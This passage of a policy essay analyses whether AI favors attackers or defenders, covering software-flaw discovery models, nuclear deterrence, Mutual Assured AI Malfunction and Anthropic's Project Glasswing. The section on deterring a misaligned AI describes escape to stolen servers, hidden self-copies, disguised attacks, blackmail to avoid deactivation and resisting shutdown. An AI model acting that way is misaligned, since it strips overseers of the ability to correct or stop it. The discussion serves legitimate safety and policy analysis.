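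### Whether the flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win in the long run only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. They cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks defenders will eventually be able to find and fix every flaw in a piece of software.

Current AI has not reached that point in complicated software. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 12 core components of Windows, each with the same output budget. GPT-6 Sol found 51 flaws in the first third of its budget, 22 in the second and 43 in the last, so it was not running out of flaws to find. Grok 4.7 found 18, then 6, then 1. A defender with only Grok might have concluded that few flaws remained, although Grok had found only 25 in total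 and Sol found 116.

When a leader's AI stops finding flaws in its software, there may still be flaws that the AI can't recognize. Suppose the AI can recognize 100 flaws and a later generation can recognize those and 50 more. A leader that has fixed all 100 still faces 50 zero-days if a follower builds the later generation first.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue. A flaw joins when it appears and leaves when a defender repairs it or an attacker exploits it. In one example, arrivals, attacks and repairs all become four times as fast. The typical number of open flaws stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If the defenders don't speed up, exploits rise to 13.23.

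In the symmetric case, attackers win the same share of races as before, but there are four times as many races. The harm therefore depends on whether AI multiplies the number of flaws. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the researcher Andrew Lohn expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products to defend, but thinks it may also help people design software with fewer weaknesses.

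Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a more alarming result. They treat finding a flaw and repairing it as separate steps, and assume that attackers working on a flaw attract more attackers. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws, and also more slowly than they clear the queue of repairs. The authors start with attacker growth at 0.15, discovery at 0.25 and repair at 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. Then they double the capability of both sides:

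| | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defenders' discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defenders' repair, net of new arrivals | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | no upper limit |

Repair is now fast, but discovery is slower than attacker growth. Most flaws still attract a limited number of exploits, but the average number per flaw has no limit because defenders miss a few flaws for a very long time, and those attract enormous numbers of exploits.

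Attacker growth nearly quadruples because the example assumes that attackers recruit others twice as fast but still take as long as before to exploit the flaw and move on. If AI also doubled the speed of that step, growth would be 0.30, and the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. Equal progress can therefore leave defenders worse or better off, depending on which parts of an attack AI accelerates. A more robust result is that the slower defensive step, whether finding flaws or repairing them, sets the limit. A leader that puts all its effort into finding flaws gains little once repair is the slower step, and the same holds for repair when finding is slower.

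All these models also assume that AI gives each side more of what it already has. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, call this quantitative change. Britain and Germany racing to build more dreadnoughts before the First World War is their example, whereas the first dreadnought was a qualitative change. They think qualitative changes are much harder to forecast, because both sides work out the tactics for a new weapon partly by trial and error. A superintelligent follower might invent a kind of attack that exploits no known flaw, and a leader could saturate the known attack surface without stopping it.

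### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If each finds 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker then has 25 zero-days on average, but it has none if both find the same 50. Correlation between the searches therefore favors the defender, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that searches by highly optimized tools may be more correlated than searches by people working in their own ways.

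Before AI tools, different parties seldom found the same software flaws. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and estimated that independent parties rediscovered 12.7 percent of them. By May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the head of the Linux project, was complaining of "enormous duplication" in reports to its private security list, because different people were finding the same bugs with the same AI tools. He called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" in his message, which GamingOnLinux (2026) reproduced.

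In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how much ten inexpensive models overlapped in the flaws they found. They gave each model the files containing 95 flaws that their company's AI had already found. With a short briefing on the code and four attempts, each model found between 38 and 65 of them. All ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If the models had found flaws at the same rates but independently of one another, there would have been less than a one-in-five chance that even one flaw was found by all ten.

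Different models' findings overlap less when the flaws are difficult. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. In the Windows experiment, Kim and colleagues counted 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown flaw. In 77 of them, another model had already examined the same function and never reported a flaw there.

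These results may mean that flaws have a rough order of difficulty, and that a more capable AI can find harder ones. If the order were exact, a leader that had fixed the 95 easiest flaws would face no zero-days from a follower that could find only the 90 easiest, whereas the independent formula gives 4.5. A modest lead would then protect the leader very well, but only from followers that were still behind. A follower that overtook the leader would find flaws the leader had missed. The Windows results suggest that the real order is looser, so even a weaker follower would sometimes find some of these too.

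### Several rounds, and attacks that need one success

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round in which each side makes all its investments. They suspected that more rounds would not change the pattern of scaling, but had not explored this in depth. Even if the pattern holds, the order of events matters to a leader. Suppose both sides' efforts rise from 10 to 50 to 90 to 100 over four years. The attacker's zero-days go from 9 to 25 to 9 to none, but a defender that loses in the second year gains nothing from being safe in the fourth. Further rounds can also help the defender, because an attacker that uses a zero-day risks revealing it.

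The model counts the attacker's zero-days, which is a suitable measure for a criminal gang that earns more with each one. For an attacker that needs only one, a better measure is the chance of having at least one, and this hardly falls as both sides improve. If each side finds exactly 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has a zero-day unless both happened to miss the same flaw, so its chance is 99 percent. The chance is at least as high when both sides find the same smaller number of flaws, down to one each. It then drops to zero when the defender finds the last flaw, instead of declining gradually as in the first table.

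Large systems have more flaws, so both sides must find a larger share of them before the attacker has almost no zero-days left. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds 99 percent of them, the attacker still has about ten that the defender missed.

A defender can be fairly safe without finding every flaw if it forces attackers to combine several. Nobody has found every flaw in software as large as Windows. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. If a defender has repaired 95 of 100 flaws at random, the chance that four particular flaws are all still open is about one in a million. A capable attacker would look for any combination that worked, so its chances would be better than that.

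### Whether the balance changes much at all

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that technology moves the offense-defense balance much. His main evidence is a graph of deaths in war as a share of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

Tabarrok's second case is computer security. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a lone criminal today can use more computing power than IBM had ever produced by then. Attacks continue, but attackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok's tentative explanation for this stability is that attackers also have to defend. Invaders must hold what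 they conquer, and hackers must protect their own systems, so a technology that favors offense helps them attack but also makes them more vulnerable.

The software model suggests another explanation for the computer case. If the number of flaws grows as fast as the effort to find them, the share that are zero-days stays the same. With 1,000 flaws and efforts of 500 on each side, a quarter of all flaws are zero-days, just as with 100 flaws and efforts of 50. For decades, better tools may only have kept up with new code. AI would change this if it found flaws much faster than people and machines wrote them.

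Recent figures show no sharp change in the balance, but they cover a short period. CyberScoop reported that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. No major AI model built to find flaws was running for the whole six months, and the count includes only publicly credited discoveries, so it leaves out any flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

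Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law and policy, replied to Tabarrok in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*. O'Keefe first objects that deaths in war do not measure the balance, which describes how easily one particular side can defeat another. Strong defense can even raise the death toll by making wars longer, as in the First World War. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* supports this point with a model in which a large offensive advantage makes war more likely but also smaller and quicker. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely held less than 1 percent. This growth looks more like the result of a long series of successful conquests than of a stable balance.

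O'Keefe also argues that a brief advantage can be enough. Many states in history have destroyed or absorbed others, and the conqueror's later need to defend itself did not help the victims. An AI would not always have to defend itself afterward, because once it no longer needed human labor, it could poison the atmosphere with little danger to itself. This weakens Tabarrok's explanation for the stability when the attacker is a misaligned AI.

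O'Keefe also takes the graph as a sign that the worst wars are becoming more destructive, because wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide appear only after 1600. This point is less convincing. A commenter replied that wars may simply have come to involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but added little to the global death rate. O'Keefe accepts that past wars have killed barely 1 percent of humanity, and that this record alone gives no reason to expect a war that kills nearly everyone.

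If Tabarrok is right, a leader should be willing to wait. Followers would be about as dangerous as rivals have always been, and striking first would risk a war to prevent a shift that probably isn't coming. The leader also shouldn't expect its own AI to make it invulnerable. If O'Keefe is right, the leader has to judge its security by the worst few months rather than the average over centuries. Offensive-then-defensive scaling gives a reason to expect such months, when AI can find many flaws and defenders have not yet fixed most of them. Waiting is then reasonable if the leader can finish the repairs before a capable follower arrives, but risky otherwise.

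## Nuclear weapons and the alternative of deterrence

From 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, only the United States had a bomb that could destroy a city. American planners expected the Soviet Union to catch up, and they knew of no complete defense against bombers. Under the original argument, a leader that could not harden its cities had to strike first or remain exposed. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

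### The American monopoly

Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear lead, while it lasted, to wage preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly supported a form of it to force the Soviet Union into a world government, according to Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea through the American military. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, reasoned that most attacking bombers would reach their targets, so the only defense was to destroy the enemy's air power first. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini also advised that offensive measures would generally be the only effective defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to President Truman with the paragraphs giving this advice marked. Policy did not change, and in 1950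 the Air Force removed Anderson from his post for recommending preventive war in an interview.

The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). The Soviet figures are the Central Intelligence Agency's estimates and forecasts from 1950, as given in the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs, estimated at midyear |
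|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | none |
| 1946 | 9 | none |
| 1947 | 13 | none |
| 1948 | 50 | none |
| 1949 | 170 | first test in August |
| 1950 | 299 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25–40 |
| 1952 | 841 | 45–90 |

For most of the American nuclear monopoly, the arsenal was too small to win a war. Gentile describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 military study of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It predicted that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but have little effect on the public's will to fight, and might even unite people behind their government. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe.

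The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly for these reasons. It also warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, that even more people abroad would doubt the war was just, and that a stable international order would be hard to build afterward. It made an exception for striking an enemy whose attack was already on its way. Otherwise, it recommended arming quickly to delay the point, perhaps in 1954, when the Soviet Union could launch a disastrous surprise attack.

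Truman rejected preventive war on principle, later writing that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a history of such decisions, considers moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason for American restraint. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler had.

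All these reasons favored restraint, so we can't tell from this case which of them would have been enough alone. An AI leader that could stop a follower by quietly corrupting one training run would face weaker moral objections and no equivalent of the Soviet army. The monopoly is therefore poor evidence that leaders hold back when preemption involves little harm or risk. It is better evidence that a leader can have an unstoppable weapon and still be unable to stop a follower without unacceptable harm or risk.

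### Protecting the weapons instead of the cities

The National Security Council also worried that once both sides had large arsenals, these might be "an incitement to war" rather than a deterrent. If either side could destroy the other's bombers in a surprise attack, each would have a reason to strike first.

The solution was a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe how states achieve it. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the government.

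Deterrence works without making cities any easier to defend, because a state can hide a few submarines much more easily than it can shield millions of people. It also reverses the usual asymmetry between attacker and defender, since the attacker now has to destroy every submarine to prevent retaliation. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and its rival has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is still about 65 percent. Even if the rival's chance against each submarine rises to 99 percent, there is almost a 10 percent chance that one survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A breakthrough that revealed all the submarines at once would be far more dangerous than this calculation suggests, because the chances would no longer be independent.

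The fourth premise of the original argument leaves out deterrence, which offers a way to live with exposure to a follower. The follower gains the weapon and could use it, but it expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from an attack.

Once states depend on retaliation, defending cities can make war more likely. Suppose a state has 300 missiles and its rival builds interceptors that can stop 15. If the state launches all 300, 285 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 95 percent of the missiles, the interceptors can stop all 15 that remain. The interceptors are therefore most useful to a state that attacks first, which is why strategists considered missile defense destabilizing and why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit it in 1972.

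Hardening against AI could cause similar alarm. A leader that vaccinated only its own population against a new pathogen might appear to be preparing to release it. Fixing software that everyone uses is less threatening because it also protects the leader's rivals.

### When winning costs too much

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe include deterrence in a formal model of two equal states. Each state has resources worth 1 per year and spends some of them on arms. In peacetime the states split the value of the issues they dispute. If they go to war, one eliminates the other, takes its territory and no longer needs to arm. Even an attacker certain of victory does better to stay at peace if:

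cost of war > (disputed issues) / 2 + δ × (rival's territory + arms spending)

The right-hand side is the winner's gain, which consists of the other half of the disputed issues and, from the next year onward, the territory and the savings on arms. The factor δ is the weight a state gives next year relative to this year. If the issues are worth 0.4, the territory 0.3, the arms spending 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the gain is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.56. An attack isn't worthwhile if the winner would lose more than 56 percent of its resources in the war, a loss the model spreads over every later year.

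The offense-defense balance does not appear in this formula. When war is this costly, which the three authors call the Pyrrhic victory condition, peace is stable no matter how easy the war would be to win. They think the condition may hold for many countries today, because nuclear powers with a secure second strike can make any victory ruinous. Effective missile defense would make the condition less likely to hold.

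If war is less destructive than this, the balance matters again, and the states' welfare falls and then rises as offense gets easier. When defense is strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so the states are at peace and spend little on arms. As offense gets easier, they need larger armies, and eventually they fight. Arms spending in war peaks when neither attacker nor defender has an advantage, because extra forces then affect the outcome most. As the offensive advantage grows further, the states spend less on arms and fight shorter wars. In the model, each military operation has a chance of stalemate that depends on the balance, so the average war takes two operations when the balance is even and 1.1 when offense has a ten-to-one advantage.

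In Japan, for example, warlords behind strong castles fought for more than a century without any of them winning outright. Siege cannon and permanent armies then allowed three successive rulers to unify the country by 1600, and a long peace followed.

The model suggests that partial defenses are risky for an AI leader, because shifting the balance from strongly offensive to roughly even could leave both sides worse off, with larger arsenals and longer wars. But strong offense ranks second in the model only because the surviving state goes on to enjoy the peace, a benefit people would not get if a misaligned AI won quickly.

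The paper also lists dangers that its model leaves out, including accidental nuclear war, harm to other countries, and the period when a new nuclear state cannot yet retaliate reliably. States have attacked followers before those followers could retaliate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the Stuxnet attack damaged Iran's nuclear program. Deterrence replaced preemption only for followers that got through this period.

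### Whether AI could break the second strike

Lalwani describes three ways an AI leader might escape nuclear deterrence. It could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or build missile defenses good enough to stop any weapons that remain. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI will probably not make any of these reliable enough for a leader to risk a war.

Submarines are the hardest targets to find, because seawater blocks radar and the ocean distorts sound and is full of noise. An AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes, but the other side could play recordings of submarines as decoys. AI is better suited to finding missile trucks, which requires recognizing patterns in more images than analysts can study, but a state can hide trucks under netting or build fake ones. An attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation,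 so a president would have to trust an untested claim that the AI had found every target.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented a disarming strike. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leader's costs about tenfold by automating engineering and paperwork. If an interceptor then costs $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, missile defense becomes affordable, as do large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one.

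Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold saving will be difficult. At the two rocket companies in the comparison, research and overhead account for about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI made all of this work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold saving, one company would also have to cut its spending on building and launching rockets by two-thirds, and the other by four-fifths. Pimpale points out that part of this spending is also office work, and that some components are expensive mainly because of testing and design. The comparison with missiles also leaves out decoys, which Winter-Levy says are often much cheaper to build than interceptors.

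The speed of AI progress matters more than any of these estimates. Most of the countermeasures are simple, but states need time to adopt them. Winter-Levy notes that the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. Lalwani accepts that a very fast AI takeoff could change the conclusion. Even then, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an attack that disabled nearly all of a rival's arsenal could leave dozens of warheads.

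A rival that fears its nuclear weapons will soon be useless may act before the leader can disarm it. It may build more weapons, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or attack the leader's AI industry. By trying to escape deterrence, the leader could therefore provoke an attack.

### Deterring a misaligned AI

The United States could deter Soviet leaders because it knew who they were, they had lives and cities to lose, and they could expect to keep both if they didn't attack. A follower state whose AI obeys it could be deterred for much the same reasons. The Office of Net Assessment's history warns that deterrence may fail against groups that govern no cities or don't mind retaliation, and the same could be true of a misaligned AI acting alone.

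A defender first has to know whom to punish. That is easy if the AI runs in a known data center, but an escaped AI could run on stolen servers and make its attack look like another country's work. The defender will get a later chance to respond if the AI wants to rule, because it will have to reveal itself eventually, but an AI that only wants people dead can stay hidden.

The AI must also value something the defender can threaten. Most goals are easier to achieve with computers, money and continued existence, so most AIs would have something to lose. Some evidence suggests that current models respond to the prospect of being caught. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested three leading models in scenarios where models in earlier research had blackmailed people to avoid deactivation. As the audit probability stated in the instructions rose from zero to 95 percent, harmful behavior fell by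 18 to 49 percentage points. These models could do little about an audit, but a much more capable AI might be able to prevent one.

Some AIs would not fear being shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. A threat of shutdown might deter the first kind of agent, but it would give the second kind a reason to do what the threat is meant to prevent. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the goal of being turned off so that it won't resist its developers, but the threat of shutdown would not deter such an AI.

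An AI that does want to survive can make hidden copies of itself, which would serve the same purpose as a state's submarines. The defender would have to find every copy, and the AI might accept losing most of them if one could carry on with its goals. The defender also needs a means of retaliating that survives the attack. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. An aligned AI could do something similar, but people would have to trust it to control weapons after they died.

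The last condition, that the AI expects to survive if it holds back, may be the hardest to meet. Suppose a misaligned AI thinks an attack has a 10 percent chance of success. If it also expects its developers to leave it running as long as it behaves, it has a lot to lose by attacking. But if it expects them to discover its real goals within a month and retrain it, it gains almost nothing from restraint, so a 10 percent chance is better. A harsher threat would add little, because the AI already expects to lose nearly everything. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the AI's decision as a similar choice between confronting humans and cooperating with them, which includes letting them shut it down.

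Developers could make restraint more attractive to a misaligned AI by promising to preserve it, or to let it pursue some of its goals, if it reveals itself. The AI would have to believe them, and they would have to give up some freedom to retrain or delete a dangerous system. An AI might also hold back without a promise because it expects a better opportunity later. Deterrence would then give the leader time to harden likely targets, but the AI would become more dangerous as its opportunities improved.

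### Threatening the project instead of the AI

States may be able to deter people from building a misaligned AI, even if nobody can deter the AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes doing this through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state seeks unilateral dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as attacks on data centers. Rivals have reason to do this because they would otherwise face a dominant state if the project succeeded, or an AI that nobody controls if it failed. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make the first state hold back.

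Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation, because data centers are large and easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see more of what happens inside their data centers, and build those data centers far from cities.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the leader is the likely target of preemption. The original argument is about whether the leader can tolerate its followers, but they also have to decide whether to tolerate its lead. Rivals that expected the leader to dominate them could destroy its data centers even if it had never attacked anyone.

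Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state that stops its AI program loses the program, and so does a state that continues and is sabotaged. Continuing can even be the better choice, because if sabotage works 80 percent of the time, a state that continues still has a 20 percent chance of getting superintelligence, while a state that stops has none. For the threat to deter, the state would also have to lose something else, such as data centers that its ordinary businesses use, or face a serious risk of war.

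Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival races anyway. Small acts of sabotage would signal that worse could follow. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, especially handing AI research entirely to AI. If it still refused to negotiate, its intentions would be clear. They also doubt that any state facing such a response would keep racing regardless of the consequences.

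This is a good answer to the objection that sabotage is useless, but much of it describes delaying a rival rather than deterring one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. They add that it doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the AI safety research institute MIRI, concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

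Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will delay American AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China will then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The second and third steps are uncertain partly because AI improves gradually. A nuclear strike is a clear event, but the United States could keep enlarging its training runs without ever giving China an obvious moment to attack.

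MAIM also conflicts with hardening. Delaney's list of policies for people who favor MAIM includes leaving AI developers short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and disrupt their projects without using missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for the models themselves, to keep them away from terrorists. Developers would have to keep thieves out while leaving foreign intelligence services a way to interfere. And if training a dangerous AI no longer required a large data center, rivals might not know what to sabotage.

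## Finding and patching software flaws before followers can

Hardening had its first large trial in spring 2026. Anthropic had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and worried that some would release such models without safeguards. It therefore withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it first to organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair their flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

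Anthropic was in a similar position to the leader with eight months, but the stakes were lower because the likely attackers were criminals and states with weaker tools, and nobody had to stop a misaligned AI from taking over. The trial is still good evidence of how quickly a willing leader can get the world's software repaired.

### Who had access and what they found

According to Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners had access to the model at launch. They included Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Google, which was building rival AI models. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could also use it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

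One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

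Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first update on the program, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks.

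It is hard to tell how much of this was due to a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from building exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations was 262 percent above their 2025 average, but spending on looking for flaws had also risen sharply, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them.

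If so, Anthropic's lead in finding flaws was smaller than it appears from the totals. Both defenders and attackers could have started much of the work earlier with models already on sale. Anthropic's lead was larger in building exploits, which helps attackers directly and helps defenders mainly by proving that a suspected flaw is real.

### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both models through a simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On June 2 Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models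 within 6 to 12 months.

By mid-August, four publicly released closed models had completed the same simulated attack, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A closed model's developer keeps the parameters private and can still block misuse or ban a user.

Developers of open-weight models lose that control once they publish the parameters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier. If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November, though AISI did not predict that the lag would hold. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts but fell well short of the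 best closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it never built an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choice. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

Defenders therefore had only weeks before a rival had a roughly comparable model, but several months before anyone could download one and remove its safeguards. The later date matters more for ordinary crime, but the earlier one matters more to a leader who fears that a rival's AI is misaligned, because blocking customers' requests does not restrain an AI that acts on its own.

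### From a discovered flaw to an updated computer

The case of wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that billions of devices use, illustrates how much work follows a discovery. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine, so an attacker could have run a fake bank site that looked real. Before anyone was safer, people had to take five more steps:

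1. A security researcher reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and reports it to the maintainers, the programmers responsible for the code.
2. The maintainers write a fix.
3. They check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.
4. They release a new version, and companies that use the code build it into updates for their own products.
5. The owners of those products install the updates.

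The developers of wolfSSL have fixed this flaw, but that protects only the devices whose makers and owners have completed the last two steps.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. As of November 2, 2026, they were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
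| Candidates that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Finding flaws is now much faster than confirming them. The security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic says this human review is the bottleneck. The firms confirmed 94 percent of what they reviewed, which makes it tempting to skip the review. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without it. Some had asked for unreviewed reports. The rest, who are often volunteers and already overloaded, have to check the reports themselves. In May, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

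By November, maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. That figure makes the program look worse than it was, because many reports were recent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the program's records when the program was almost five months old and found that about 2,500 reports had reached maintainers. That was about half of the November total, so the other half was no more than two months old, and the industry customarily gives maintainers 90 days. But even if all the fixes were for older reports, about three-quarters of the older reports would still have been unfixed. Anthropic thinks its count misses some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

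The backlog was also growing. Between Garrity's examination and November 2, candidates rose by about 11,800 and fixes by about 210. In the queueing models of software flaws, the slower step sets the limit, and here that step was clearly repair.

Critics questioned the totals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Garrity found that the public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. Claude also overrated the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. The backlog of serious flaws is probably smaller than Anthropic's early announcements implied, which is good for defenders,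 but the inflated ratings also lead them to spend time on flaws that matter little.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait, and some of those people may be attackers.

### Why writing the fix is not the main obstacle

AI could already write fixes for many software flaws before Mythos Preview existed. In 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that repair software without human help. The organizers planted flaws in open-source software, and the teams' systems found 77 percent of them and patched 61 percent, or about four patches for every five flaws found.

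If contest systems could do that in 2025, an inability to write code probably doesn't explain why maintainers had fixed only 12 percent of the reported flaws in late 2026. A contest can accept a patch that stops the attack and passes a set of tests, but a maintainer also has to support the change for years and consider users whose programs depend on the old behavior.

Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws with an ordinary commercial model. By late May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Fixing a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed mainly to ownership. A company can tell its programmers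 to fix its own code, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to go through a disclosure process and wait for volunteers.

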